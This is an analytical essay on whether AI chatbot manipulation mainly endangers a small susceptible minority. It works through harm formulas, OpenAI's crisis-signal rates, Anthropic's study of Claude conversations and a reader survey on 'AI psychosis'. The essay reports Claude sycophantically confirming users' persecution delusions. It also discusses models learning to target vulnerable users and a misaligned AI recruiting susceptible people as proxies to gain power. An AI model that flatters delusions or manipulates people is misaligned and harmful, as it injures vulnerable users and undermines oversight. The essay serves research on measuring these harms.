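# Assessing the Threat of AI Manipulation to a Small Susceptible Share of Users

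## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for information, advice and sometimes company. To measure how much a conversation changes what people believe or do, researchers usually run experiments that compare participants who talk to a chatbot arguing for a position with participants who do not. The result describes the average participant. Meanwhile, doctors, families and journalists have reported individual users who became delusional or harmed themselves after long exchanges with a chatbot. These reports motivate the claim that the realistic danger of AI manipulation is to a few people who are unusually open to influence, because even a tiny share of so many users is a large number of people.

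The claim that AI manipulation threatens a small susceptible share of users cannot be disproved if it is stated loosely. Every tragic case seems to confirm it, and an experiment that finds a small average effect seems not to count against it. To test the claim, an assessor has to define its terms and then specify which numerical results would disprove it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, and divides it by method. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses this weighing, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut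 and colleagues, 2024) had made the same distinction for generative AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user toward an objective that the user cannot see.

The choice of definition decides which cases get counted. A chatbot may go along, night after night, with a man's growing conviction that his neighbours are spying on him, even though it has no hidden objective and nobody designed it to defeat his judgement. A strict reading of either definition would exclude this case, although it is the kind that made people worry. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* itself lists AI-associated psychosis among the consequences of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) avoids this problem by treating manipulation as four separate questions: whether the system has an incentive to change the user,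 whether it does so with intent, whether it does so covertly, and whether harm follows. For a claim about injured users, the question of harm comes first, and the other three help explain how the injury came about.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the harm manipulation does to a person's reasoning, even when it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or conduct change in a way that harms them. The claim that AI manipulation threatens a small susceptible share of users is about outcome harm. Counting how often a model appeals to fear or guilt measures the process, and in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments that frequency did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

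The average effect of an influence is the mean difference in belief or behaviour between people exposed to it and people not exposed. Effect heterogeneity is how much the influence's effect varies from person to person. The susceptible minority is the small share of users on whom a given influence has a much larger effect than on most people. This minority can differ from one influence to another, since someone unmoved by any political argument may still be very susceptible to flattery or romance.

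### One point for everyone, or fifty points for a few

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, and a 100-point scale measures how firmly each user holds some harmful belief. In one scenario, every user moves up by 1 point. In another, 0.1% of users (800,000 people) move up by 50 points and nobody else moves. The average effect in the second scenario is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 points, a twentieth of the average in the first.

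Which world is worse depends on how harm grows with the size of the shift:

| How harm grows | Everyone moves 1 point | 0.1% move 50 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to the shift | 800 million units | 40 million units |
| With the square of the shift | 800 million units | 2 billion units |
| Only from shifts of 50 points or more | no one harmed | 800,000 people harmed |

If harm is proportional to the shift, the assessor needs only the average, and the world of small shifts is twenty times worse. If harm rises steeply enough with the shift, the world of small shifts becomes the less harmful one. The bottom row shows the extreme case, in which harm occurs only above a threshold. People who worry about the susceptible few usually have this case in mind. For example, a person who becomes slightly more inclined to think that their medication is poison keeps taking it, but at some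 stronger level of belief they stop.

Real thresholds, though, apply to the level of belief rather than the size of the shift. If people act on the belief only when they reach 90, a 1-point push changes the conduct of anyone who was already between 89 and 90. If 0.1% of all users are in that range, the world of small shifts also produces 800,000 new actors, the most the other world can produce. So the claim holds only if harm has a threshold and few people are just below it.

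Both look plausible for delusions, but the second is plainly false for voting, because the threshold between two candidates lies in the middle of the scale, where undecided people cluster. If 2% of users are within a point of that threshold, a uniform 1-point push changes 16 million votes. Akbulut and colleagues reason similarly about measuring mild harms, noting that a low level of harm to individuals may add up to a large one for society. An assessor who applies the fifty-point picture from psychosis to elections will look for large shifts in a few users, when a small shift across all users can change many votes.

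### What the assessor has to estimate

The expected harm from the susceptible minority over a stated period, say a year, is a product of four quantities:

$$H = N \times s \times \Delta p \times v$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $s$ the share who are susceptible, $\Delta p$ the amount by which the chatbot raises each susceptible user's probability of committing a harmful act, and $v$ the severity of the act. With 800 million users and a susceptible share of 0.1%, an added probability of 1 in 100 gives 8,000 acts a year, while 1 in 100,000 gives eight. The phrase "a tiny share of hundreds of millions" describes only $N$ and $s$, but the thousandfold difference between these results comes entirely from $\Delta p$.

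The formula also shows what would refute the claim. Write $\Delta p_s$ for the added probability among the susceptible and $\Delta p_r$ for the added probability among everyone else. For acts of equal severity, the minority accounts for most of the added harm only if

$$s \times \Delta p_s > (1 - s) \times \Delta p_r$$

At a share of 0.1%, the chatbot must add at least 999 times as much risk for a susceptible user as for an ordinary one. That ratio is hard to meet unless ordinary users face no added risk at all.

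$N$ should count only people exposed to the influence being assessed. If that influence is months of intimate conversation, someone who asks for a recipe once a week does not count. The definition of susceptibility used for $s$ has to rest on something observable beforehand, such as a history of psychosis or a pattern of use. If an assessor defines the susceptible as those who came to harm, $\Delta p$ equals one by definition and the assessor learns nothing from it. The rates of crisis signals that developers publish cannot simply stand in for $s$, because they record how users write and not how strongly the chatbot affects them.

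$\Delta p$ is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the chatbot, so a count of bad outcomes among users overstates it. As for $v$, El-Sayed and colleagues list eight kinds of harm from AI persuasion, including economic, physical, psychological and political harm. Lost savings and a suicide can't be measured in a common unit, so it is better to run the estimate separately for each kind of act.

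### Three versions of the claim

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how, and what they would need to succeed. People who say that the danger lies with the susceptible few have at least three different threat models in mind, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

In the most modest version of the claim, the harm is unintended. The chatbot behaves in much the same way toward everyone, agreeable and always available, and most people are unaffected while a few get worse. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model detecting who is vulnerable, so an assessor cannot rule it out by finding no manipulative intent. Testing this version requires evidence that the chatbot causes the harm, meaning that people at risk do worse with it than similar people do without it. Transcripts of a chatbot endorsing a delusion are relevant, but they cannot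 show that the delusion would otherwise have faded.

In a second version, learned targeting, the model treats susceptible users differently because training rewarded it for doing so. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay from the time of GPT-3, warned that training on naive customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even if no one set out to build a persuasive machine. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* adds a reason why the effect might concentrate on some users: a system that can influence people easily will often have an incentive to do so, while one with little power over them may not. If some users are easier to influence than others, the incentive is stronger for them. Researchers can test for learned targeting by holding the request fixed, varying the signs of vulnerability in the user's messages, and checking whether the answers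 get worse. A positive result would show that the model treats these users differently, but not how many real users give off those signs or what happens to them.

In the most alarming version of the threat, an operator (a business or person who deploys the model under their own instructions) or a misaligned AI (a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) deliberately seeks out susceptible people and gets them to act on its behalf. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a speculative forum post, argues that an AI seeking power could recruit many human proxies and back whichever ones made progress. It cites people with "AI psychosis", who it says wreck their lives for the sake of a chatbot persona, as proof that some adults can already be swayed. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* argues more soberly that many other routes to disaster, such as the theft of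 a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), also involve getting a human to do something.

But a delusion alone does not make someone a useful accomplice. *Risks from AI persuasion* notes that inducing conviction in a chosen belief seems much harder than producing one of the delusions to which human brains are already prone, though it raises the possibility that "whom to trust" might be an exception. The claim that AI could be used to exploit susceptible people deliberately therefore needs evidence that a system can find them, lead them to a particular act, and keep them reliable until they have done it. Cases of AI psychosis provide little such evidence. Experiments that give a model a covert goal come closer. Akbulut and colleagues did this but left the question of exploiting vulnerable populations to future work. Google DeepMind (2026), where the team works, says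 it is still exploring how to test ethically where users might be more susceptible.

### The case against treating hyper-persuasion as a leading threat

Sceptics point to psychological research on how people influence one another, which has found mostly small effects. The foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request prepares the way for a larger one, explains only 2–3% of the variation in whether people comply. Opening with an outrageous request and then retreating to a modest one gets more people to say yes, but has no reliable effect on what they then do. Across 59 experiments with 34,000 participants, political advertisements moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Effects that do appear often shrink within weeks. *Risks from AI persuasion* also gives an evolutionary reason to expect small effects: people who were easily manipulated by untrustworthy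 strangers would have fared badly, so easy ways to manipulate people should be rare.

Sceptics argue that AI can use old persuasion techniques on more people and for longer, but does not make the techniques much stronger. They can point out that the only spending decision to shift significantly in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments involved a bonus of about a dollar. They conclude that hyper-persuasion, meaning the power to talk people into things they were not already open to, is not a serious threat at present. They also conclude that a misaligned AI could not rely on it, and that people who want to reduce AI risk would do better to work on other problems. They make an exception for dependence on AI companions that builds up over months, and want much more research on it.

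Much of this is compatible with the claim about the few. The sceptical evidence concerns the median person, whom the claim already assumes to be hardly affected. If anything, weak effects on ordinary users make it easier for the minority to account for most of the harm. Even forecasts from people worried about AI persuasion have tended to concern typical users. *Risks from AI persuasion* defines "highly competent persuasion" as a probability of about one half that a person who talks to the AI comes to trust it above other sources. A system that gained this trust from one in a thousand of its 800 million users would fall far short of that threshold, even though it would affect 800,000 people.

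Ranking AI threats also does not show whether the claim is true. Someone can accept the claim and still think other defences deserve the money more, because that view compares manipulation with other AI risks, while the claim compares two places where manipulation might do damage.

The disagreement is over reliability, and it bears mainly on deliberate use. Sceptics are right that an AI which must win over one particular official cannot count on doing so. But some plans could use anybody. If one person in a thousand can be steered, and each attempt is independent, then 5,000 attempts will find at least one such person more than 99% of the time. The risk of exposure grows in the same way. If one attempt in a thousand leads someone to raise the alarm, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly do that too. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* opens with a friend's similar objection that people, unlike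 software, notice new exploits and push back. The dispute therefore depends on whether the harm requires a particular person or any willing one, and on how many failed approaches the plan can survive.

Another objection is that the claim understates the threat. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser has been right for months and then falsely reports that a longtime aide is disloyal. The politician believes it because trusting the adviser has always worked out well. The politician isn't unusually susceptible, and according to the post, the method would probably work on most people. The post is about systems far more capable than those behind the reported cases of delusion. If it is right about them, $s$ rises as models improve, and an estimate made with one generation of chatbots will be too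 low for the next.

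## Counting the users who show signs of crisis

Two developers have published figures relevant to how many people the claim concerns. OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users send messages containing crisis signals. A crisis signal is wording that a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a human reviewer flags as a possible sign of psychosis, mania, suicidal intent or unhealthy attachment, rather than a diagnosis. Anthropic measured how often answers from its model Claude could distort a user's judgement. Neither company tried to count the people a chatbot had made worse, so estimating that number from their figures requires several corrections.

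### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three rates for users active in a given week, each with a matching rate for messages. The technology newsletter Platformer converted the user rates into headcounts in *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had.

| Signal | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
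| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit indicators, and suicidal thoughts without a plan) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding up the headcounts gives 2.96 million, but OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of signal. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, there would be only 1.2 million different people. The published figures do not show where in that range the total lies.

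Comparing the message rate with the user rate gives a rough estimate of the share of a flagged user's messages that show signs of crisis. For psychosis and mania, the message rate is a seventh of the user rate. If flagged users write as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs of psychosis or mania. If they write seven times as many, about one in fifty does. This estimate doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI used a broader definition for messages than for users.

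The 0.07% figure uses a narrower definition than the claim about susceptible users. OpenAI's system for classifying conversations also includes isolated delusions, as a less severe signal, but the published rate describes emergencies. It may well exclude a man who is convinced that his neighbours are spying on him but otherwise eats, sleeps and goes to work.

OpenAI calls the analysis initial, says the estimates "may change materially", and notes that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the results when events are this rare. It also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. That figure does not measure how well anyone can tell which users are in crisis.

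The user base has grown by half since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gave no new rates for crisis signals. In November, Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, gave a figure of 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). At the 2025 rates, 1.2 billion users would include 840,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million in each of the other two groups. But this assumes that the 400 million new users resemble the earlier ones, and that people write to the newer models the way they wrote to the older ones. Quoting the 560,000 figure with its date is safer.

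### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service over about a week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations instead of people. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations where the problem was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three scales measure the exchange's potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements, or take over their decisions. The other four measure the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority.

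A "severe" rating for reality distortion potential means Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. In one cluster of such cases, users suspected someone was watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Over 30 to 50 exchanges, the persecution stories grew more elaborate. Claude rarely invented the false belief. The most common mechanism was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

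In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs of actual distortion, meaning that the user announced a change of mind ("you've opened my eyes") or described acting on the false belief. They looked for these signs in both moderate and severe cases. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and about 720 of them, or roughly one in ten, showed signs of actual distortion. Dividing 0.048% by the 0.076% of conversations rated severe would give nearly two-thirds, but that calculation wrongly leaves out the moderate cases. Sharma and colleagues regard their figure for actual distortion as a probable lower bound, since people who act on a belief later may never come back to mention it.

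To check Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched the person exactly in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%. But a one-level error can turn a moderate rating into a severe one. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 245 conversations had moderate reality distortion potential, five times the share with severe potential. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, this would add about 0.04 percentage points to the severe rate, more than half of the published 0.076%.

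Other errors lower the count. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model threw out about 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe for distortion potential. The paper's confidence interval for actual distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, doesn't account for any of these errors. It reflects only sampling error, which is small with 1.5 million conversations.

In the study, about 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or imminent danger to the user's safety. The more vulnerable the user appeared, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe distortion potential, and the more often that potential came with signs of actual distortion. This is the study's most useful finding for the claim about the few, because it is what an assessor would expect if the damage falls mainly on people who are already struggling.

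This is still a correlation, and it may overstate the link for two reasons. The same model rated both the user's vulnerability and Claude's conduct from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could push up both ratings. The comparison also pools all topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, against less than 1% of those on software development, and people in distress are presumably more likely to be discussing relationships than software.

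Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Approval fell below the baseline when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often because they regretted it. But it stayed above the baseline among users who had apparently adopted a false belief. People who choose to rate a conversation aren't typical users, so the size of the gap may not carry over to everyone else. Still, counting complaints would probably undercount cases, because people who have just become convinced of a conspiracy theory have no reason to complain.

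The finding also matters for training, since developers use human approval to decide which answers to train a model to give. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers for this purpose, on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so the preference model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for such answers nor counteracted it.

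### Why the two sets of figures cannot be compared

The similarity between OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% is a coincidence, so neither figure confirms the other.

The first figure is a share of users and the second is a share of conversations. Suppose every Claude user has ten conversations a week. If each severe conversation belongs to a different person, 0.76% of users have one in a given week. If the severe conversations all come from people whose every conversation is severe, the share is 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so we cannot tell from their data which share is closer to the truth.

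The two figures also measure different sides of the conversation. OpenAI counted what users wrote, so a woman in a manic episode stays in its count even if ChatGPT answers her perfectly. Anthropic's severe rating depends on what Claude did. If Claude gently disagreed with the same woman and suggested a doctor, her conversation would be rated "none" for reality distortion, and if Claude always responded perfectly, Anthropic's figure would be zero.

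Severe vulnerability, at about 0.3% of Claude conversations, is a closer match for OpenAI's figures because it describes the user. But it includes bereavement, domestic abuse and financial collapse, which need not involve psychosis or suicidal intent. People also use the two services differently, and software development accounts for about 40% of the Claude conversations, which lowers any rate calculated over the whole sample.

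The claim about the few depends on how many people are in danger, get a bad answer and end up worse off because of it. Neither company has published that number or enough data to work it out. OpenAI reports that its updated model gave acceptable answers in 92% of a set of difficult mental health conversations. But OpenAI chose those conversations because its models tended to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the remaining 8% by 560,000 therefore would not show that 45,000 people a week get bad answers.

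### How rare conditions produce false alarms

A classifier that is nearly always right can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 0.07% of users are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% (the share of real cases it flags) and a specificity of 99.9% (the share of other users it does not flag). Among one million users, it would flag 630 of the 700 real cases, along with 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people.

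The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really are what the flag says. Here it is 630 out of 1,629, or 39%. The raw rate of flags is 0.163%, more than double the true rate. In general, for a true rate $\pi$, sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$,

$$PPV = \frac{\pi \, Se}{\pi \, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)}$$

OpenAI illustrates the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It does not say how many it tolerates, or whether it corrected the published rates for them.

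If 0.07% is an uncorrected rate of flags, the calculation can be run backwards to find the true rate. A specificity of 99.9% is then impossible, because false alarms alone would come to about 0.1% of users. The specificity must be at least about 99.93%. Above that level, the answer depends heavily on error rates that OpenAI has not published:

| Specificity | Sensitivity | True rate | Real cases among 800 million | Positive predictive value |
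| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.95% | 90% | 0.022% | 178,000 | 29% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 0.067% | 533,000 | 86% |
| 99.99% | 50% | 0.120% | 960,000 | 86% |

All three rows would produce the same headline figure of 560,000 people. The last row shows that the true number can also be higher than the published one. A classifier analyzes only what people type, so it may miss somebody who hides their symptoms or who uses ChatGPT in a manic week only to draft a business plan.

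These specificities apply to users, and each user sends many messages. Suppose a user sends 100 messages a week and is flagged if any one of them is flagged. To keep that user's weekly chance of a false alarm at 0.1%, the classifier can wrongly flag only one harmless message in 100,000, assuming its errors are independent. Heavy users are more likely to be falsely flagged because they send more messages, so false alarms could partly explain a finding that heavy users are more often in crisis.

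In Anthropic's study, the scale for treating Claude as an authority wrongly flagged code comments such as "Problem solved, my master" and users who had ordered Claude to call *them* master. A crisis classifier could similarly flag novelists and people worried about a relative.

To measure the positive predictive value, clinicians can read a random sample of flagged conversations and record how many are genuine cases. Finding the missed cases is harder. If one unflagged user in 10,000 is a real case, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 unflagged users to find one. It is more efficient to sample mostly from users who score just below the threshold, then weight the results to represent all users. Either way, people have to read many conversations. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI's tiny team reviewing disturbing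 ChatGPT messages cannot keep up.

### From a weekly count to a yearly one

OpenAI's figures are weekly prevalences, meaning the share of users who show a signal during one week. Estimating harm over a year requires the number of different people affected in that year, which also depends on incidence, the rate at which new cases appear. If 560,000 people are flagged each week, the yearly total could range from 560,000, if they are the same people every week, to 52 times as many, if they are different people each week. The higher figure is about 29 million, or 3.6% of 800 million users.

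The truth depends on how long people stay flagged. Suppose that the weekly count $W$ holds steady, and that each person has one unbroken episode lasting $d$ weeks on average. The first week contributes $W$ people, and each of the next 51 weeks adds $W/d$ new ones, so the yearly total is

$$Y = W\left(1 + \frac{51}{d}\right)$$

The total is 7.7 million if episodes last four weeks and 2.9 million if they last twelve. These totals are only a rough guide, because real people relapse, or stop using ChatGPT for a while and come back. But they show that the yearly figure could be off by a factor of ten even if every flag were correct.

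False alarms make a yearly count less accurate than a weekly one, because they tend to fall on new people each week. If the 700 real cases in the earlier example of a million users stay ill all year, the classifier will catch practically all of them at some point. But if its mistakes are random, it will also flag about 5% of the healthy users at least once, or about 50,700 people. The positive predictive value then drops from 39% for one week to about 1.4% for the year. In reality the mistakes won't be fully random. A novelist writing about psychosis, for example, will be flagged week after week, which lowers the number of people wrongly flagged, but multiplying a weekly count by 52 still produces a total made up mostly of false alarms.

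A weekly count also overrepresents long episodes. Somebody in crisis for ten weeks is ten times as likely to be counted in any given week as somebody whose crisis lasts one week. If long delusions do the most damage, the weekly figure may describe the people of most concern fairly well, while missing most of those whose crisis was brief.

### What an outside check would need

Nobody outside OpenAI can verify its estimates. The company did not disclose in its post how many users it sampled, over which dates, or how often its classifiers were wrong. The technical document it published the same day, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives the models' test scores but does not explain how the company estimated prevalence. OpenAI also has a stake in the numbers because it is defending mental health lawsuits that a California court has combined into a single proceeding. None of this shows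 that the estimates are wrong. Platformer credited the company for publishing them at all, and hoped for updated figures within six months or a year.

OpenAI could resolve most of these counting problems by publishing a fairly small amount of additional data. For false alarms, it could publish the results of a blind review by clinicians, with the positive predictive value and the estimated share of missed cases for each of the three signals. For the time problem, it could publish how many different users it flagged over one, four, twelve and fifty-two weeks, without revealing anyone's conversations. A table of overlaps would show how many people are in the three groups in total. To show a trend, the company would have to run one fixed version of its classifiers on old and new data, since it warns that its methods will change and that future measurements may not be comparable.

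Anthropic has disclosed more about its method. Sharma and colleagues published the full classification instructions for *Who's in Charge?*, so another developer could apply them to its own chatbot. The International Conference on Machine Learning included the paper in its 2026 programme, but peer reviewers do not re-read the conversations behind a paper.

In a separate programme, Anthropic gave researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR access to results from its usage-analysis tool, then released the same results publicly. It removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the conversation clusters it reviewed for each partner, and kept the final say over what to share. Outsiders can use such summaries to look for patterns the company missed, but not to check whether a conversation rated "severe" deserved the rating. To check the ratings, independent clinicians would have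 to read a sample of the original conversations inside the company, under confidentiality, and be free to publish the error rates they find.

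## Separating the chatbot's effect from what users brought with them

Even a perfect count of crisis signals would show only the state users were in, not whether a chatbot caused it. People who call suicide helplines are often suicidal before they call, and distress may likewise lead people to chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of severely distressed adults who use generative AI turn to it for help, compared with nearly a third of adult users overall.

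According to the base-rate objection, the published signals may reflect only the ordinary amount of mental illness among hundreds of millions of people. To answer it, an assessor has to estimate how many users would have been in crisis without the chatbot.

### What population figures predict

SAMHSA (2026), the US government's mental health agency, surveys more than 60,000 people a year. In 2025, 5.3% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, 1.8% had made a plan and 0.9% had attempted it. Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, the figures were 10.3%, 5.1% and 2.9%.

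The closest match for OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15%, which covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, is the 1.8% of adults who made a suicide plan in the past year. By the formula used earlier for yearly totals, 0.15% a week becomes 1.8% a year if the average episode lasts about four and a half weeks. The yearly figure would be 4.0% if episodes last two weeks and 0.8% if they last twelve. Nobody has published the duration, so these data can't show whether ChatGPT users are in more or less danger than other people.

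English survey data could in principle avoid the mismatch in time periods. *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm*, by Butt, Randall and colleagues, reports that 6.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Interviewers also asked whether the thoughts had last occurred in the past week, which would match a weekly signal, but the headline results cover only the past year and lifetime. The question includes thoughts that the person would never act on, so it is much broader than OpenAI's category for users. People also reported more when typing their answers into a laptop than when speaking to an interviewer. They may disclose even more to a chatbot, or may never raise the subject with it.

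The definitions differ more for psychosis. In *Psychotic Disorder*, Brown, Liubertiene and colleagues used a structured clinical examination to identify people who had had a psychotic disorder in the past year. Such disorders are so rare that the researchers had to combine surveys from 2007, 2014 and 2023/4 to get enough cases to analyse. Surveys of this kind usually find a rate somewhat below 1%. If the rate among ChatGPT's 800 million users is 0.5%, 4 million of them have a psychotic disorder in a given year, not counting anyone with mania alone. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is about a seventh of that. If one in seven of those 4 million people is acutely unwell in a given week and it shows in their messages, they would account for OpenAI's whole figure without ChatGPT having had any effect.

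A careful comparison would also adjust for age. *Estimated prevalence of severe mental illness in England* reports that, in medical records, severe mental illness is most common among people aged 45 to 64 and least common among those aged 14 to 24. Suicidal planning is far more common among American adolescents than among adults. A young user base should therefore have less established psychosis and more suicidal planning than the general population.

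These base rates don't rule out harm from chatbots. If only a third of users who are planning suicide tell ChatGPT, and the share who tell it matches the rate of suicide planning in the general population, then the true rate among users is three times the population rate. But the base rates do show that the signals could occur without any chatbot influence, so 560,000 can't be treated as a count of victims.

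### Estimating excess cases

Excess cases are cases that would not have occurred, or would have been milder, without the chatbot. For new cases among $N$ users over a year, the number is

$$E = N\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

where $r_1$ is the rate at which users become ill and $r_0$ the rate at which the same users would have become ill without the chatbot. Nobody can observe $r_0$, so researchers need a comparison group to stand in for it. A badly chosen group can produce thousands of excess cases out of nothing.

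Suppose that people with a history of psychosis have a 20% chance of relapse in a year, and that 25 in 100,000 other people have a first episode, which is close to what epidemiologists usually find. Suppose also that chatbots have no effect, but people with a history of psychosis are twice as common among heavy users as among light users.

| Group of one million | Share with earlier psychosis | Relapses | First episodes | Total |
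| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light users | 1% | 2,000 | 248 | 2,248 |
| Heavy users | 2% | 4,000 | 245 | 4,245 |

Heavy users have nearly twice as many episodes, an excess of 2,000 cases per million, but this excess disappears if the analyst looks separately at people with and without a history of psychosis.

Now suppose the chatbot does cause harm among the million light users. If it raises the risk of relapse by a tenth, from 20% to 22%, it causes 200 excess relapses. If it doubles the risk of a first episode, it causes about 250. A small increase in risk for people who are already ill therefore does almost as much harm as a doubling of risk for everyone else, and it is much harder to detect. Ten out of eleven relapses would have happened anyway, and no doctor could tell which ones the chatbot caused.

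### Scott Alexander's reader survey

For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to count cases directly by surveying readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2025. He did not tell them what the survey was about, so that people with a story to tell would be no more likely than others to take part. He asked whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases.

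Alexander guessed that each respondent had about 50 relatives and co-workers. Adding 100 friends gives 150 contacts each and 623,400 across all respondents, so 77 cases is about 1 in 8,000. Chatbots had been popular for roughly a year, so he treated this as a yearly incidence and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

Halving the guess of 150 contacts per respondent would double the estimated rate. To check the method, Alexander also asked how many of these contacts had an identical twin or were called Michael. The survey's rates were within a tenth of a percentage point of the known ones (0.3% against 0.4% for twins, 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels). If respondents had been thinking of 75 people each, the share of Michaels would have come out at about half its true value. This is good evidence for the assumed number of contacts, but weaker evidence for the number of cases. People know their friends'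 names, but they may not know that a friend has a delusion or that a chatbot was involved.

Sixty-six of the descriptions were clear enough to classify. Alexander set aside six that did not sound psychotic, such as people who treated an AI as a romantic partner, and sorted the rest into four groups:

| What the respondent described | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Diagnosed psychotic illness before the AI use | 19 |
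| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor, such as certain drugs or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor; strange new ideas, but otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor; apparently full psychosis | 6 |

Only the last group fits the popular picture of a chatbot driving a healthy person mad. It makes up a tenth of the classified cases, so Alexander put the strict incidence at 1 in 100,000 a year. The group has only six cases, a count so small that the expected number could be anywhere from about two to thirteen. "No known risk factor" also means only that the respondent did not mention one.

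Neither rate measures excess cases. The loose rate includes people who were already psychotic and people who never became clinically ill. The strict rate leaves out people with risk factors, some of whom might have stayed well without a chatbot. It also isn't adjusted for coincidence. If 25 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode every year, many of them will be chatbot users, and their friends will look for an explanation. If friends blamed the chatbot for just one in 25 first episodes that would have happened anyway, that would account for the whole strict rate.

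Applied to 800 million users, Alexander's rates give 80,000 and 8,000 cases a year. This assumes that all of his respondents' contacts used chatbots. If only half did, the rates per user would be twice as high. If episodes last four weeks, OpenAI's weekly count for psychosis and mania implies 7.7 million people a year, about a hundred times Alexander's higher estimate.

Most of the gap comes from what the two counts include. OpenAI's classifiers flag a woman with long-standing schizophrenia whenever her symptoms show in her messages, while Alexander's survey counts her only if a friend notices a change and connects it with AI. False alarms also inflate OpenAI's number. Alexander's respondents are richer and better educated than the general public, though he thinks their greater interest in AI roughly offsets this. Because of these differences, dividing 80,000 by 7.7 million does not give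 the share of crises that ChatGPT caused.

### What clinicians have recorded

Clinicians have different impressions of how common these cases are. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but that it never came. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed enough patients with AI-related delusions to start a study. Both impressions are compatible with Alexander's rates, which imply 10 to 100 cases a year in a city of a million people, spread over all its clinics.

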